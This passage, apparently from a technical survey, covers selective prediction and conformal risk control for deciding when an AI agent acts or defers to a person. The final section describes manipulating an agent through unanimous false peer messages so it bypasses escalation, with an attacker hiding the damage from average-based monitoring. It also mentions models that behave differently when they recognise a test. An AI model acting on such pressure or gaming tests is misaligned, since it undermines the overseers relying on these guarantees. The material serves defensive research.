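The main result, in the last row, was a 2% error on ImageNet, guaranteed with probability 99.9%, at almost 60% coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv called it unprecedented. The networks are long out of date, but comparing them is still instructive, since replacing VGG-16 with the better ResNet-50 raised coverage by six points at the same target. Allowing one guess instead of five reduced coverage by more than half.

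The test error stayed within the target in all 38 reported settings, but the paper's bounds look too tight. For the 1% target on CIFAR-10, the network made about 31 errors on some 3,900 accepted calibration images, and the paper gives a bound of 0.99%. Solving the paper's equation for those counts, with δ divided by 13, gives about 1.5%. The same calculation for the headline result gives about 2.3% instead of 2%. A guarantee at the 99.9% level would have required slightly looser targets or lower coverage.

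The method is still in use, although newer models have replaced those networks. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses it to decide when to accept a molecular structure that a program has matched to a mass spectrum. *READY or Not* (2026), on AI agents in companies, treats the choice between accepting an agent's work and escalating it to a person as the same kind of selective prediction.

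### Coverage as a second requirement

Selection with Guaranteed Risk starts with a trained model and does not guarantee how often it will answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv wrote that the most challenging open question was how to train the model and its refusals together. Two years later, in *SelectiveNet* (2019), they trained a single network to do both for a coverage fixed in advance. They compare this to an exam in which students answer five questions out of ten. A student who knows this beforehand can study only the five easiest topics. On CIFAR-10, the network's error was 0.86% at 80% coverage, compared with 1.05% for an ordinary confidence threshold, and 0.32% at 70% coverage, compared with 0.42%. They note that Selection with Guaranteed Risk can make such a network meet a risk target.

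Coverage is also easier to calibrate than risk, because handovers can be counted without knowing which answers were right. When the researchers set the ordinary threshold on the training images, a target of 75% coverage led to 64% on new ones. Setting the threshold on a fresh set of unlabelled images corrects this. With 5,000 of them, the true coverage lies within 2.8 percentage points of the target with probability 99.9%.

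A user may need guarantees on both risk and coverage, since an agent that almost never acts can meet a strict risk target and still be useless. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) jointly certifies an upper bound on selective risk and lower bounds on coverage and the system's net value. If no threshold satisfies the limits on risk and coverage, the procedure reports that instead of returning the closest one. The net value subtracts a known cost for every abstention, so this method needs the cost that Pietraszek had left out. On COCO, an image-labelling benchmark, the certificate supported 22 percentage points more coverage than a standard bound, but on another, ADE20K, the standard bound was better.

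## Conformal risk control and its relatives (2019 onward)

Selection with Guaranteed Risk estimates the error rate at a threshold and adds a margin for sampling error. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, uses the rank of a new case among old ones. It returns a set of answers. Suppose an office program files letters under ten headings and scores how badly each heading fits. The office takes 999 past letters, sorts the scores of their correct headings from lowest to highest, and picks the 900th. For a new letter, the set contains every heading that scores no higher than that. Since exchangeability makes every rank equally likely for the correct heading's score, the set contains that heading with a probability of at least 90%.

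An agent could act when the set holds one heading and ask when it holds several, but the 90% guarantee applies to all letters together, not to the ones the agent acts on. If only 20% of letters produce a one-heading set and all the misses fall among them, half of the agent's actions are wrong. The guarantee also weights every miss equally. Later methods still calibrate a single number on past cases, but they let the user choose the loss.

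### From prediction sets to other losses

In their 2021 paper on risk-controlling prediction sets, Bates and colleagues give the example of a brain scan, where missing a stroke might have a loss of 100 and missing a normal result a loss of 0.1. Their method computes an upper confidence bound on the expected loss at each threshold. It then picks the most permissive threshold such that the bounds at that threshold and all more cautious ones are below α.

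If the true risk only falls as caution rises, this search needs no correction for the number of thresholds, because only the bound at the single point where the risk crosses α has to hold. The method can pick a threshold on the wrong side of that point only if this bound is too low, which happens with probability at most δ.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021; published in a statistics journal in 2025) removed the requirement that risk fall as the threshold becomes stricter. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the risk exceeds α. A small p-value means that calibration results this good would be rare if the hypothesis were true. A multiple-testing procedure then returns a list of thresholds, with a probability of at most δ that the list contains any whose risk exceeds α. One such procedure, used by *CascadeFilter*, tests thresholds from strictest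 to most lenient and stops at the first failure. The user may choose any threshold from the list, even by a criterion measured on the same data.

The method can also enforce several limits at once by requiring a threshold to pass a test for each. In one experiment with 8,000 calibration images, the program was allowed to reject at most 5% of ordinary images as foreign and to miss the right label in at most 1% of the rest. With δ set to 10%, the procedure broke a limit in 10% of the random splits, so it was no more cautious than the guarantee required.

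### The conformal risk control rule

Conformal risk control makes a weaker promise and needs a much smaller safety margin. Let L₁(t), …, Lₙ(t) be the losses on the n calibration cases when the deference threshold is t, and let B be the largest loss possible. The rule picks the most permissive t for which

(L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

In effect, conformal risk control adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss and requires the average loss, including that case, to stay within the target. If no threshold meets this requirement, the agent always defers. The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues has four steps.

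1. Imagine that the outcome of the new case were already known. One could then find the most permissive threshold t* at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α.
2. The order of the cases has no effect on t*. Under exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at t* equals that average and is at most α.
3. The real rule uses B in place of the unknown loss. Since B is at least as large, the rule's threshold is at least as cautious as t*.
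4. Extra caution never increases the loss, so the expected loss at the rule's threshold is also at most α.

The second step uses exchangeability, the third uses the bound on the loss, and the fourth uses the condition that the loss never rises as the agent becomes more cautious. The rule also keeps the expected loss from falling far below the target. The expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1) if the cases are independent, the losses have no shared jumps, and the agent would exceed the target without deferring.

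### Nine errors or four

For an agent that defers, let the loss be 1 if the agent acted and was wrong, and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is then the marginal risk, and B is 1. With 999 calibration cases and α at 1%, the number of errors plus one must be at most 10, so the rule allows up to nine errors.

The office agent from the first section errs on 3% of its proposals, or about 30 of the 999. The threshold is the tenth-lowest score among those 30, and the agent acts on anything strictly below it. The agent makes about eight errors per thousand proposals at a threshold of 0.30 and about 15 at 0.50, so the threshold would be a little above 0.30 and coverage a little above 80%. A new proposal does harm only if it is wrong and scores below the threshold. It is then one of the ten lowest-scoring wrong proposals among all 1,000, counting the new one, and the chance of that is at most 10 in 1,000.

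This 1% is an average over calibration sets. If the cases are independent, 46% of calibration sets lead to a true marginal risk above 1%, and 5% lead to a risk above about 1.6%.

An office that wants 95% confidence in its own threshold must allow fewer errors. If a threshold fixed in advance has a true risk of exactly 1%, the chance of seeing four or fewer errors in 999 cases is 2.9%, and the chance of five or fewer is 6.7%. A 95% guarantee therefore allows at most four errors. Bates and colleagues' argument extends this limit to a threshold chosen after looking at the data, because marginal risk never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious.

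| Calibration cases, α = 1% | Errors allowed for the average promise | Errors allowed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | None; always defers | None; always defers |
| 99 | 0 | None; always defers |
| 299 | 2 | 0 |
| 999 | 9 | 4 |
| 9,999 | 99 | 83 |

The right-hand column uses the exact binomial bound, which Bates and colleagues recommend whenever the loss is always 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality is cruder because its margin depends on the number of cases but not on the observed error rate. For 999 cases, it adds 3.9 percentage points to the observed rate, so it could not certify a 1% error rate even with no errors.

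A promise about the average can also be converted into a high-probability one, but the method is more conservative. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. For an average of 1% and a δ of 5%, this gives a ceiling of 20%. The paper lowers the ceiling to 2.7% by splitting the calibration set into parts, three for this δ, and taking the strictest of the resulting thresholds. To certify 1% this way, the office would need a threshold with no errors in its 999 cases, instead of four. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues left the method out of their experiments because it was so conservative.

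### The certifiability floor

If losses are never negative, the rule can pass a threshold only when B is at most (n + 1)α. The smallest risk target it can support, called the certifiability floor, is therefore B/(n + 1). For losses between 0 and 1, the floor is 1/(n + 1), which is 1% with 99 cases and 0.1% with 999. If the target is below the floor, the agent always defers, even if it made no errors on the reviewed cases. A target of one in a million would take 999,999 reviewed cases with no errors below the threshold.

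No other rule can avoid this limit. Suppose n + 1 cases arrive in random order, and exactly one is a wrong action with a very low uncertainty score. With probability 1/(n + 1), that case comes last, after a calibration set with no wrong actions. Any fixed rule that would let the agent act at that point has an expected loss of at least 1/(n + 1). This argument is a special case of a theorem by Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*. They show that a rule that ignores the order of the calibration cases is valid under every exchangeable distribution if and only if it passes a leave-one-out test on every possible collection of n + 1 cases. The test treats each case in turn as the new one, calibrates on the rest, and requires the resulting losses to sum to at most (n + 1)α.

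The floor also rises with the largest possible loss. If the office's largest payment is £20,000, the lowest expected loss it can certify with 999 cases is £20 per proposal, twice the £10 cost of a wrong calendar entry. Capping the recorded loss at £1,000 would reduce the floor to £1, but the certified figure would leave out the part of any loss above the cap.

### Why selective risk needs different treatment

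Marginal risk always meets the condition in the fourth step of the proof, because a tighter threshold only removes actions. Selective risk does not always meet it, and the office agent's selective risk rose from 0.6% to 1.2% when the threshold tightened from 0.10 to 0.02.

One can also express a limit on selective risk using a loss for each case, equal to 1 − α for a wrong action, −α for a right one, and 0 for a handover. The selective risk is at most α exactly when the average loss is at most zero. At a target of 1%, 99 right actions offset one wrong one. Handing over a case that would have led to a right action raises its loss from −α to 0, so handing over more cases can increase the average loss.

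Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if such losses go into the conformal risk control rule unchanged, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target. They suggest replacing each loss with the highest value it takes at the current threshold or any stricter one. This works when the loss falls almost everywhere as the threshold gets stricter, but it fails for selective risk. Always deferring has a loss of zero, so the replacement removes the credit for correct actions. The remaining penalties plus the hypothetical worst-case loss that the rule adds always total more than zero, so the agent defers on everything.

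*Learn then Test* handles selective risk directly by applying the binomial bound from *Selection with Guaranteed Risk* to the accepted cases. In a demonstration on ImageNet with 5,000 calibration images, Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images, because the error rate is hard to estimate from so few cases.

Two papers from 2026 instead give guarantees that hold on average. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) analyses the simplest procedure, which takes the most permissive threshold whose selective risk on the calibration set is within the target. Its bound depends on stability, meaning how little the result changes when the calibration set gains or loses a case. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) restricts the choice to a finite list of thresholds. The expected loss may then exceed α, but the excess grows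 only with the logarithm of the list's length and shrinks as the calibration set grows. The paper also proves that the size of this excess cannot be improved in general for this rule. The near-maximal failures must therefore involve very long lists or small calibration sets. Yu and Liu point out that neither approach certifies selective risk and coverage together.

### Language models that withhold answers

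Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues were early to apply conformal risk control to a language model's refusals. They gave questions to Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023, and took its most likely answer along with ten randomly varied ones. The same model then judged how many of the ten agreed with the first. The system abstained if the number of matches was below a calibrated threshold. The loss was 1 when a wrong answer reached the user. The risk being controlled was therefore marginal, so conformal risk control applied without adjustment.

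The calibrated thresholds kept the rate of wrong answers within its limit on two question sets. On Temporal Sequences, which has many long answers, counting matches led to far fewer refusals than using the model's probability for its answer. On short trivia questions, the two scores did about equally well.

Deciding which answers were wrong was itself difficult. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 Temporal Sequences answers by hand and found that a common word-overlap measure had misjudged 45 of them. Asking the model to rate how similar each answer was to the reference reduced this to four. Applying the conformal correction to these four mistakes, they concluded that the true error rate could exceed the measured one by about five percentage points in expectation. A grader this inaccurate could not support a 1% risk guarantee for an agent.

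Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, chose to control selective risk. Their models judged which of two texts people would prefer, and an error was a judgement that differed from the human majority. A small model, Mistral-7B, judged first. If its confidence was too low, the pair went to GPT-3.5 and then, if necessary, to GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence was also too low, the pair was left unjudged. To measure confidence, the researchers showed a model examples from five human annotators in turn and averaged its five predictions. With GPT-4-turbo, this ranked judgements better than the model's own probabilities did.

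They set the thresholds by testing from strict to lenient on 500 human judgements, with δ at 10%, and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits. The results below are for summaries of online posts, with a required agreement of 90%.

| Method | Pairs judged | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo judges every pair | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo judges when at least 90% confident | 89.6% | 42.0% |
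| GPT-4-turbo, most lenient threshold within the target on the calibration set | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three models with tested thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The last two rows have almost the same coverage, but choosing the threshold without a safety margin missed the target more than half the time. The pairs the models declined were also harder for people. In a second dataset, of chatbot conversations, human annotators agreed with the majority 81.5% of the time on declined pairs and 90.2% on judged pairs.

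The savings depend on the target and on how confidence is measured. On the chatbot data, the three models cost 21.5% as much as judging every pair once with GPT-4-turbo when the target is 80% agreement and confidence is measured with one simulated annotator. They cost 2.8 times as much as that baseline when the target is 85% and there are five simulated annotators.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, avoid repeated sampling by computing the uncertainty score from a single attempt. Their models solve mathematics problems under a hard limit on tokens (the word fragments a model generates). A token's surprise is high if the model gave it a low probability, and the score is the average surprise of the most surprising tenth of the tokens in the final explanation and answer. With 300 calibration problems and a target of 6.5%, (n + 1)α is 19.565, so the rule lets through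 at most 18 wrong calibration answers and guarantees an expected marginal risk of at most 19/301, or 6.3%.

The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after they trained it to finish within the limit. The last column is derived from the one before it.

| Problem set and token limit | Right / wrong submitted, no threshold | Right / wrong submitted, with threshold | Selective risk with threshold |
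|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, 4K | 41.4% / 18.9% | 33.9% / 7.1% | 17% |
| DAPO, 8K | 57.5% / 26.4% | 39.1% / 5.9% | 13% |
| Omni-MATH, 4K | 29.3% / 30.3% | 16.7% / 5.8% | 26% |
| Omni-MATH, 8K | 38.8% / 41.8% | 18.0% / 6.5% | 27% |

The first row exceeds the 6.5% target, which is allowed because the guarantee holds only on average. When the researchers re-split the 4K-limit data 2,000 times, the average was 6.4% on DAPO and 6.3% on Omni-MATH. The last column matters more to someone who relies on the submitted answers, and it shows that more than a quarter of those on Omni-MATH are wrong. Chen and Li also tried to certify selective risk with *Learn then Test*. On Omni-MATH, 3 of 72 attempts succeeded, all at a target of 30%.

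Their comparison of thresholding with training is relevant to the penalties in Chow's rule. Penalizing wrong answers during training reduced wrong submissions on DAPO at 4K from 18.9% to 10.2%, but it also reduced right ones from 41.4% to 29.4%, partly because the model more often ran out of tokens before answering. Applying a threshold to the model trained without penalties gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than training with penalties did.

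### How much deferral a target requires

Some targets are out of reach without heavy deferral, whatever the method. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives the minimum from the agent's average loss μ when it never defers. Let p be the coverage and M the largest loss that occurs. If the selective risk is at most α, the cases the agent acts on contribute at most α × p to μ, and the rest contribute at most M × (1 − p). It follows that

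1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(M − α).

For the office agent, μ is 3% and M is 1, so a selective risk of 1% requires deferring on at least 2.02% of proposals, or 202 of the 10,000. Deferring on 202 would be enough if the score ranked 202 wrong proposals above all the others. At the threshold of 0.30, the agent defers on 2,000, about 1,800 more, because the ranking is imperfect. For losses that can take values between 0 and 1, Kotte identifies a further gap, which arises because deferring a case may remove less than the maximum loss.

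Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, using six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were extracting names, filling in structured records, answering questions and choosing among options. At targets of up to 20%, with δ at 10%, the best of three bounds certified only 80 combinations, mostly because of the models' errors. On one set of factual questions, five of the models had an average error of 80%, so a 10% target would force them to abstain at least 78% of the time. The formula for this minimum applies to any model, but the models tested are far weaker than current ones, so the count of 80 is little evidence of what a current agent could certify.

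Of the three bounds, Hoeffding's inequality uses only the sample size, and it certified 51 combinations. The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the observed variance and certified 72. The third certified the most, 80, and is based on a hypothetical gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that each successive loss will be below α. If the true risk is α or more, the bets are at best fair, so the stake has at most a 10% chance of growing tenfold. A tenfold gain therefore certifies the threshold.

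The order changes at looser targets. With a target of 30%, Hoeffding's inequality certified 42 of 179 combinations, the betting method 41 and the Bernstein bound 35. The Bernstein bound includes a fixed penalty for estimating the variance. When errors are frequent, the variance is near its maximum, so estimating it brings no benefit to offset the penalty. Kotte calculates that this reversal can begin at a target of 16.9%, with 88 accepted cases.

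All three bounds were stricter than δ required. Over five random splits, the betting method had one violation in 409 certificates, although δ allowed a 10% violation rate. A tighter bound from *Learn then Test* had six violations in 479 certificates. In two of the four tasks, every loss was 0 or 1. The exact binomial bound would be tighter still for those tasks, so some of the uncertified combinations might have passed with it. Combining several scores helped less than tightening the bound. It improved the ranking in 23 of 34 cases but certified nothing that a single score had not.

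Kotte's other impossibility result concerns conditions that change without limit. If a system learns outcomes only for the cases on which it acts, no procedure that ever acts can guarantee its selective risk at every moment. A guarantee becomes possible if the system has an independent checker or also learns the outcomes of the cases it withholds. An agent that defers to a mentor has an advantage over one that only abstains, because the mentor's decision can supply the missing outcome.

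### Using the leftover risk budget

Conformal risk control assumes the worst loss for the new case, so it can be more cautious than its guarantee requires. Bai and Ramdas use their leave-one-out test to measure how much of the permitted loss goes unused. For each possible outcome of the new case, they subtract the sum of the held-out losses from the permitted total, (n + 1)α. They then divide the remainder equally among the n + 1 cases and loosen the threshold as far as these larger allowances permit. The new threshold keeps the same guarantee and is no more cautious than the original on any calibration set. They can repeat the step, though each round requires rerunning the rule on many altered calibration sets.

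A test on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes, used 50 calibration images and a target risk of 15%. The average risk rose from 14.21% to 14.95%, and the prediction sets shrank from 10.77 labels to 8.92.

Equal sharing doesn't help an agent whose loss is always 0 or 1, because any looser threshold would raise the loss of some possible case from 0 to 1, while the extra allowance per case is at most α. It can help when losses are graded, such as money lost, mainly when the calibration set is small. For losses between 0 and 1, under the conditions of its lower bound, the original rule's expected loss can be up to 3.9 percentage points below the target with 50 calibration cases, but at most 0.2 points below with 999.

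## Thresholds calibrated in one setting and used in another (2019 onward)

Conformal risk control requires new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, but work often changes after calibration. Suppose the office agent runs at a threshold of 0.30, where it makes 80 wrong actions per 10,000 proposals. Ten of these are among the 100 payments to new accounts. The firm then takes over a competitor with hundreds of unfamiliar suppliers, and payments to new accounts rise from 1% to 20% of proposals.

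| Kind of proposal | Share at calibration | Share now | Share now ÷ share then | Wrong actions per 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 99% | 80% | 0.81 | 0.7 |
| Payment to a new account | 1% | 20% | 20 | 10 |

The agent is no worse at either task, but its marginal risk has risen from 0.8% to 2.6%, above the 1% target. The threshold is still 0.30 and the certified risk limit is still 1%, because the office computed both from the old cases. The clerk's workload may not change either, so the office will find out only if someone checks outcomes or counts the payments.

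Thresholds for language models have the same problem. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* reports that when the mix of question groups changed, the risk exceeded a 10% limit in up to 47% of trials. Changing the prompts can also void the guarantee, though targeted recalibration can restore it.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) certified thresholds for models that choose among listed options, then changed the subject area, the frequencies of the right options or the options themselves. With a 10% target, thresholds on the model's top probability exceeded the target in 5 to 15 of 27 tests. A learned score that combined several warning signs reduced this to between 3 and 5. They also ran alarms alongside the threshold. One compared how often the model picked each option with the usual frequencies, and caught 95–99%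 of the changes in option frequency that other detectors missed. The office could do the same by counting payments, though the count would not show where to set the new threshold.

### Reweighting the old cases

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, found a way to reuse old cases when the mix of cases has changed but each kind of case still turns out as it did before. This condition, called covariate shift, holds for the office as long as payments to the competitor's suppliers go wrong as often as earlier payments to new accounts did.

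Their method gives each calibration case a weight equal to its likelihood in the new setting divided by its likelihood in the old one. For the office, these are the ratios in the table, 0.81 for a routine proposal and 20 for a new payment. Tibshirani and colleagues worked with prediction sets, and Angelopoulos and colleagues later extended the idea to conformal risk control. With w for the weight of the new case, the rule picks the most permissive threshold t for which

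(w₁L₁(t) + … + wₙLₙ(t) + wB) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w) ≤ α.

If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary rule. Otherwise the threshold depends on the new case, because the formula includes that case's weight.

Suppose the 999 calibration cases consist of 989 routine proposals and 10 new payments, with weights totaling about 999. A routine email brings the total to about 1,000, so a 1% target allows a weighted loss of 10. The email's own worst-case term uses 0.8 of that. The remaining 9.2 allows 11 wrong routine actions but no wrong payments, since each would count as 20. The email threshold must therefore be low enough to exclude every wrong payment in the calibration set.

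When a new payment arrives, the total is 1,019 and the allowance is 10.2. The worst-case term alone is 20, which exceeds the allowance, so no threshold passes and the agent hands over every such payment. To act on one, the agent would need about 1,980 calibration cases from the old mix with no wrong action below the threshold, compared with 99 before the takeover.

A common rule of thumb for the information lost in weighting is the effective sample size,

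(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

For the office this is 999² divided by 4,646, or about 215. The 999 old cases are worth only about 215 cases from the new mix because so much depends on ten payments, and even 215 overstates the evidence about the payments themselves.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, predicting intervals meant to contain the noise level 90% of the time. Without a shift, the intervals contained it 90.2% of the time. On a test set that favoured certain frequencies and airflow conditions, the rate dropped to 82.2%, and the correct weights restored it to 90.8%. With these weights, the rate varied more across splits of the data than it had without a shift. An unweighted method limited to the effective sample size varied by almost the same amount, which supports the rule of thumb.

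### Cases without a counterpart, and weights that are wrong

The method requires every kind of new case to have had some chance of appearing in the old data. Suppose the agent gains the power to delete customer records, which it never had during calibration. The likelihood ratio for a deletion is then infinite. If the office recognizes this, the worst-case term outweighs everything else and the agent defers, which is the right result because no weighting of emails and payments can show how often deletions go wrong.

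The weights usually have to be estimated. Tibshirani and colleagues trained a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, without using any outcomes. If the classifier gives a case probability p of being new, the weight is p/(1 − p), up to a constant that cancels out. In the wing-section test, intervals built with either of two kinds of classifier contained the true value 91.0% of the time.

One of them, a random forest, gave a probability of 1 that a case was new in about 2% of cases, which made the weight infinite. The researchers therefore kept p between 0.01 and 0.99. This limits the weight to 99, which is too low wherever the true ratio is higher. Underestimating the weight is more dangerous than overestimating it. If the office put the weight of a new payment at 5 instead of 20, the worst-case term would fit within the allowance and the agent could start paying new accounts again. *Sharp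 training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows how to choose such a limit with a certificate. It also gives a version of the guarantee that holds with high probability for the user's own calibration set, even with estimated weights.

The wing-section data had only five measured features. An email has far more, and a classifier can find many differences between old and new emails that are unrelated to errors. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) avoids estimating the ratio and reports better results than existing methods on data with many features. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest using the ratio for a single simple attribute if only that attribute has changed in frequency and cases with the same attribute are otherwise alike. The office did this when it weighted by type of proposal.

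The shortcut fails if the competitor's suppliers are more often fraudulent than the firm's own, because a new payment would then be riskier than an old one, and a weight based on how common payments are cannot correct for that. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) provides a two-sample diagnostic for the covariate-shift assumption. Reviewing new cases is the surest remedy. In the office, 99 proposals from the new mix with no wrong actions below the threshold would support the 1% average guarantee without weights, whatever the reason for the shift.

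### A guarantee that loosens with distance

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) asked how much of the guarantee remains when the kind of shift is unknown. They measure the shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The user fixes a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, giving higher weights to cases that seem more like the next one.

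Barber and colleagues proved their result for prediction sets. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, extended it to any loss between 0 and B that never rises with caution. The rule is the weighted one above, with the new case's weight set to 1. Its guarantee is

expected loss ≤ α + B × (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

Here dᵢ is the distance between the sequence of all the cases and the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. For independent cases, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of those two cases. If the cases are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the original guarantee holds for any weights.

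The distance between the office's old and new mixes is 0.19, since the share of new payments rose by 19 percentage points. With equal weights, the formula allows a risk of about 35%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a paper on language models' tool calls, gives a simpler bound for a threshold that met its target in the old setting. This bound adds the distance once and allows a risk of 20%. The true risk is 2.6%. Both bounds are correct but of little use to the office, because they have to allow for the possibility that every additional payment goes wrong.

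Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter version that compares only the prediction errors, which helps when the drift is in features that don't affect those errors. Even then, the user rarely knows the distance. Barber and colleagues say a rough idea of how the data drifts is usually enough to choose weights, but it doesn't provide a number for a certificate.

Their weights work best against gradual drift. With a factor of 0.99, the latest case has a weight of 0.99, the one before it 0.99², and so on. On 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, ordinary prediction intervals contained the true value 85.2% of the time against a target of 90%. The weights raised this to 89.0%. Farinhas and colleagues used the same factor in simulations where a program was allowed to miss at most 20% of the correct labels. Ordinary conformal risk control missed 24.6% when conditions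 changed suddenly and 22.5% when they drifted, while the weighted version missed 19.6% and 18.2%.

These targets of 10% and 20% are much looser than the office's. With a factor of 0.99, the weights add up to less than 99 however long the record is, so the certifiability floor stays above 1% and an agent with a 1% target would always defer. A factor of 0.999 lowers the floor to about 0.1%, but it gives weight to old cases for longer and multiplies by ten the extra risk that the bound allows for steady drift.

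Sudden changes are even harder to handle. With a factor of 0.99, it takes 459 new cases after a complete break with the past for the added term to drop below one percentage point. Barber and colleagues note that very small targets are particularly difficult because the loss is additive. An extra percentage point matters little when the target is 20%, but it raises a target of 0.1% to 1.1%.

### When the agent causes the shift

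The cases can also change when the agent changes. Suppose the office installs a newer model that pays invoices more readily. The old records show what happened when the old model acted, but the new model will choose different actions. Unlike in the takeover, the office doesn't have to estimate the likelihood ratio. It can run both models on the same invoice and compute the ratio from the probabilities they give to each action.

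In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use this to decide how far a new policy may depart from an old one. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The method starts from a safe reference policy whose average loss is at most α. It then caps the new policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's probability, and rescales the capped probabilities to sum to one.

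An invented example shows the effect of a cap of 2 on an unfamiliar invoice.

| Action | Safe policy | New policy | Lower of new and 2 × safe | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the clerk | 90% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Pay by ordinary transfer | 9% | 40% | 18% | 36% |
| Pay by instant transfer | 1% | 30% | 2% | 4% |

The capped policy asks the clerk twice as often as the new policy would. Rescaling makes instant transfers four times as common as under the safe policy, rather than twice. No cap allows an action that the safe policy never takes, so the method cannot try anything new.

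An agent that writes free text has too many possible actions to list and rescale, but it can use rejection sampling instead. The agent draws an action from the new policy and keeps it with a probability equal to the fourth column divided by the third. It always keeps a request to the clerk, keeps an ordinary transfer 45% of the time and an instant transfer 7% of the time, and draws again after each rejection. It keeps about half its draws overall. A stricter cap requires more computation but no retraining.

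The calibration of β works as follows.

1. Run the safe policy and record its actions and the resulting losses.
2. Start with a cap so low that the capped policy is the same as the safe one.
3. Weight each recorded action by its probability under the capped policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it.
4. Compute the weighted average loss, including a worst-case loss for the next action.
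5. If the result is at most α, raise the cap and repeat. Otherwise stop and use the last cap that passed.

The search starts from the safe end because risk can go up and down as the cap rises. As with thresholds, picking the boldest cap that looks safe would favour caps that look safe by chance. Starting from the safe end reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, so the guarantee has an extra term. The expected loss is at most α + max(α, B − α) × ε, where B is the maximum loss and ε is the average relative change in the cap when one calibration case replaces another. With α at 1% and B at 1, an ε of 1% nearly doubles the permitted risk. The theorem also requires exact weights, which take too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them in practice.

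Their first experiment tested a related rule, without a policy cap, for losses that can rise as the rule becomes more cautious. The rule removed doubtful claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. The rule kept this share at or below every target and retained at least as many true claims as *Learn then Test* and an adapted form of conformal risk control.

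The second experiment did use the cap. A program chose which records to learn from in three datasets, on robot arms, wing noise and medical care, and some records were off limits. The cap held violations at the 20% target while the program's predictions improved. In some cases its predictions became more accurate than those of a program with no cap, apparently because the capped program wasted fewer choices on forbidden records.

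In the third experiment, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences for an artificial problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules of the problem. Caps with risk targets above 60% kept violations under control and led to slightly better sequences. Those results support the mechanism, but a 60% risk target is far higher than an office would accept for payments. None of the three experiments involved an agent that uses tools.

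Prinster and colleagues assume a stationary environment, in which the same kinds of situations keep arriving and actions keep having the same consequences. The takeover would violate this assumption, and so would a forger who noticed that the new model pays small invoices quickly and started sending more of them. The office knows exactly how its agent's behaviour has changed, but not how other people will respond. The guarantee is also an average over situations, so it doesn't limit the risk on any particular invoice.

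### Pressure from other agents

Sometimes the score changes even though the task stays the same. Suppose the agent scores a payment at 0.40 and would ask the clerk. Then several other agents send messages stating that the supplier is genuine, the score drops to 0.05, and the agent pays the same invoice. A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test would cause a similar shift without any outside influence.

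In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) measured this effect on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They calibrated prediction sets on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then showed the models the same questions with an invented conversation in which every other participant gave the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the sets contained the right answer, against a target of 90%.

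| Questions | Answering alone | With unanimous wrong peers |
|---|---|---|
| All, each model separately | 90.0% | 73.9% |
| All, the four models' probabilities averaged | 90.1% | 75.7% |
| Averaged, the tenth just above the confidence cut-off | 87.3% | 47.4% |
| Averaged, the tenth with the lowest reported confidence | 92.2% | 51.9% |

The third row covers questions where the right answer only just made it into the set. An attacker needs the answer key to find them, but can do almost as much damage without it by picking the tenth of questions on which the system reports the least confidence (last row). Attacking only that tenth lowers the overall rate from 90.1% to 86.0%. An operator who watches the average would see a small dip, even though almost half the sets under attack were missing the right answer.

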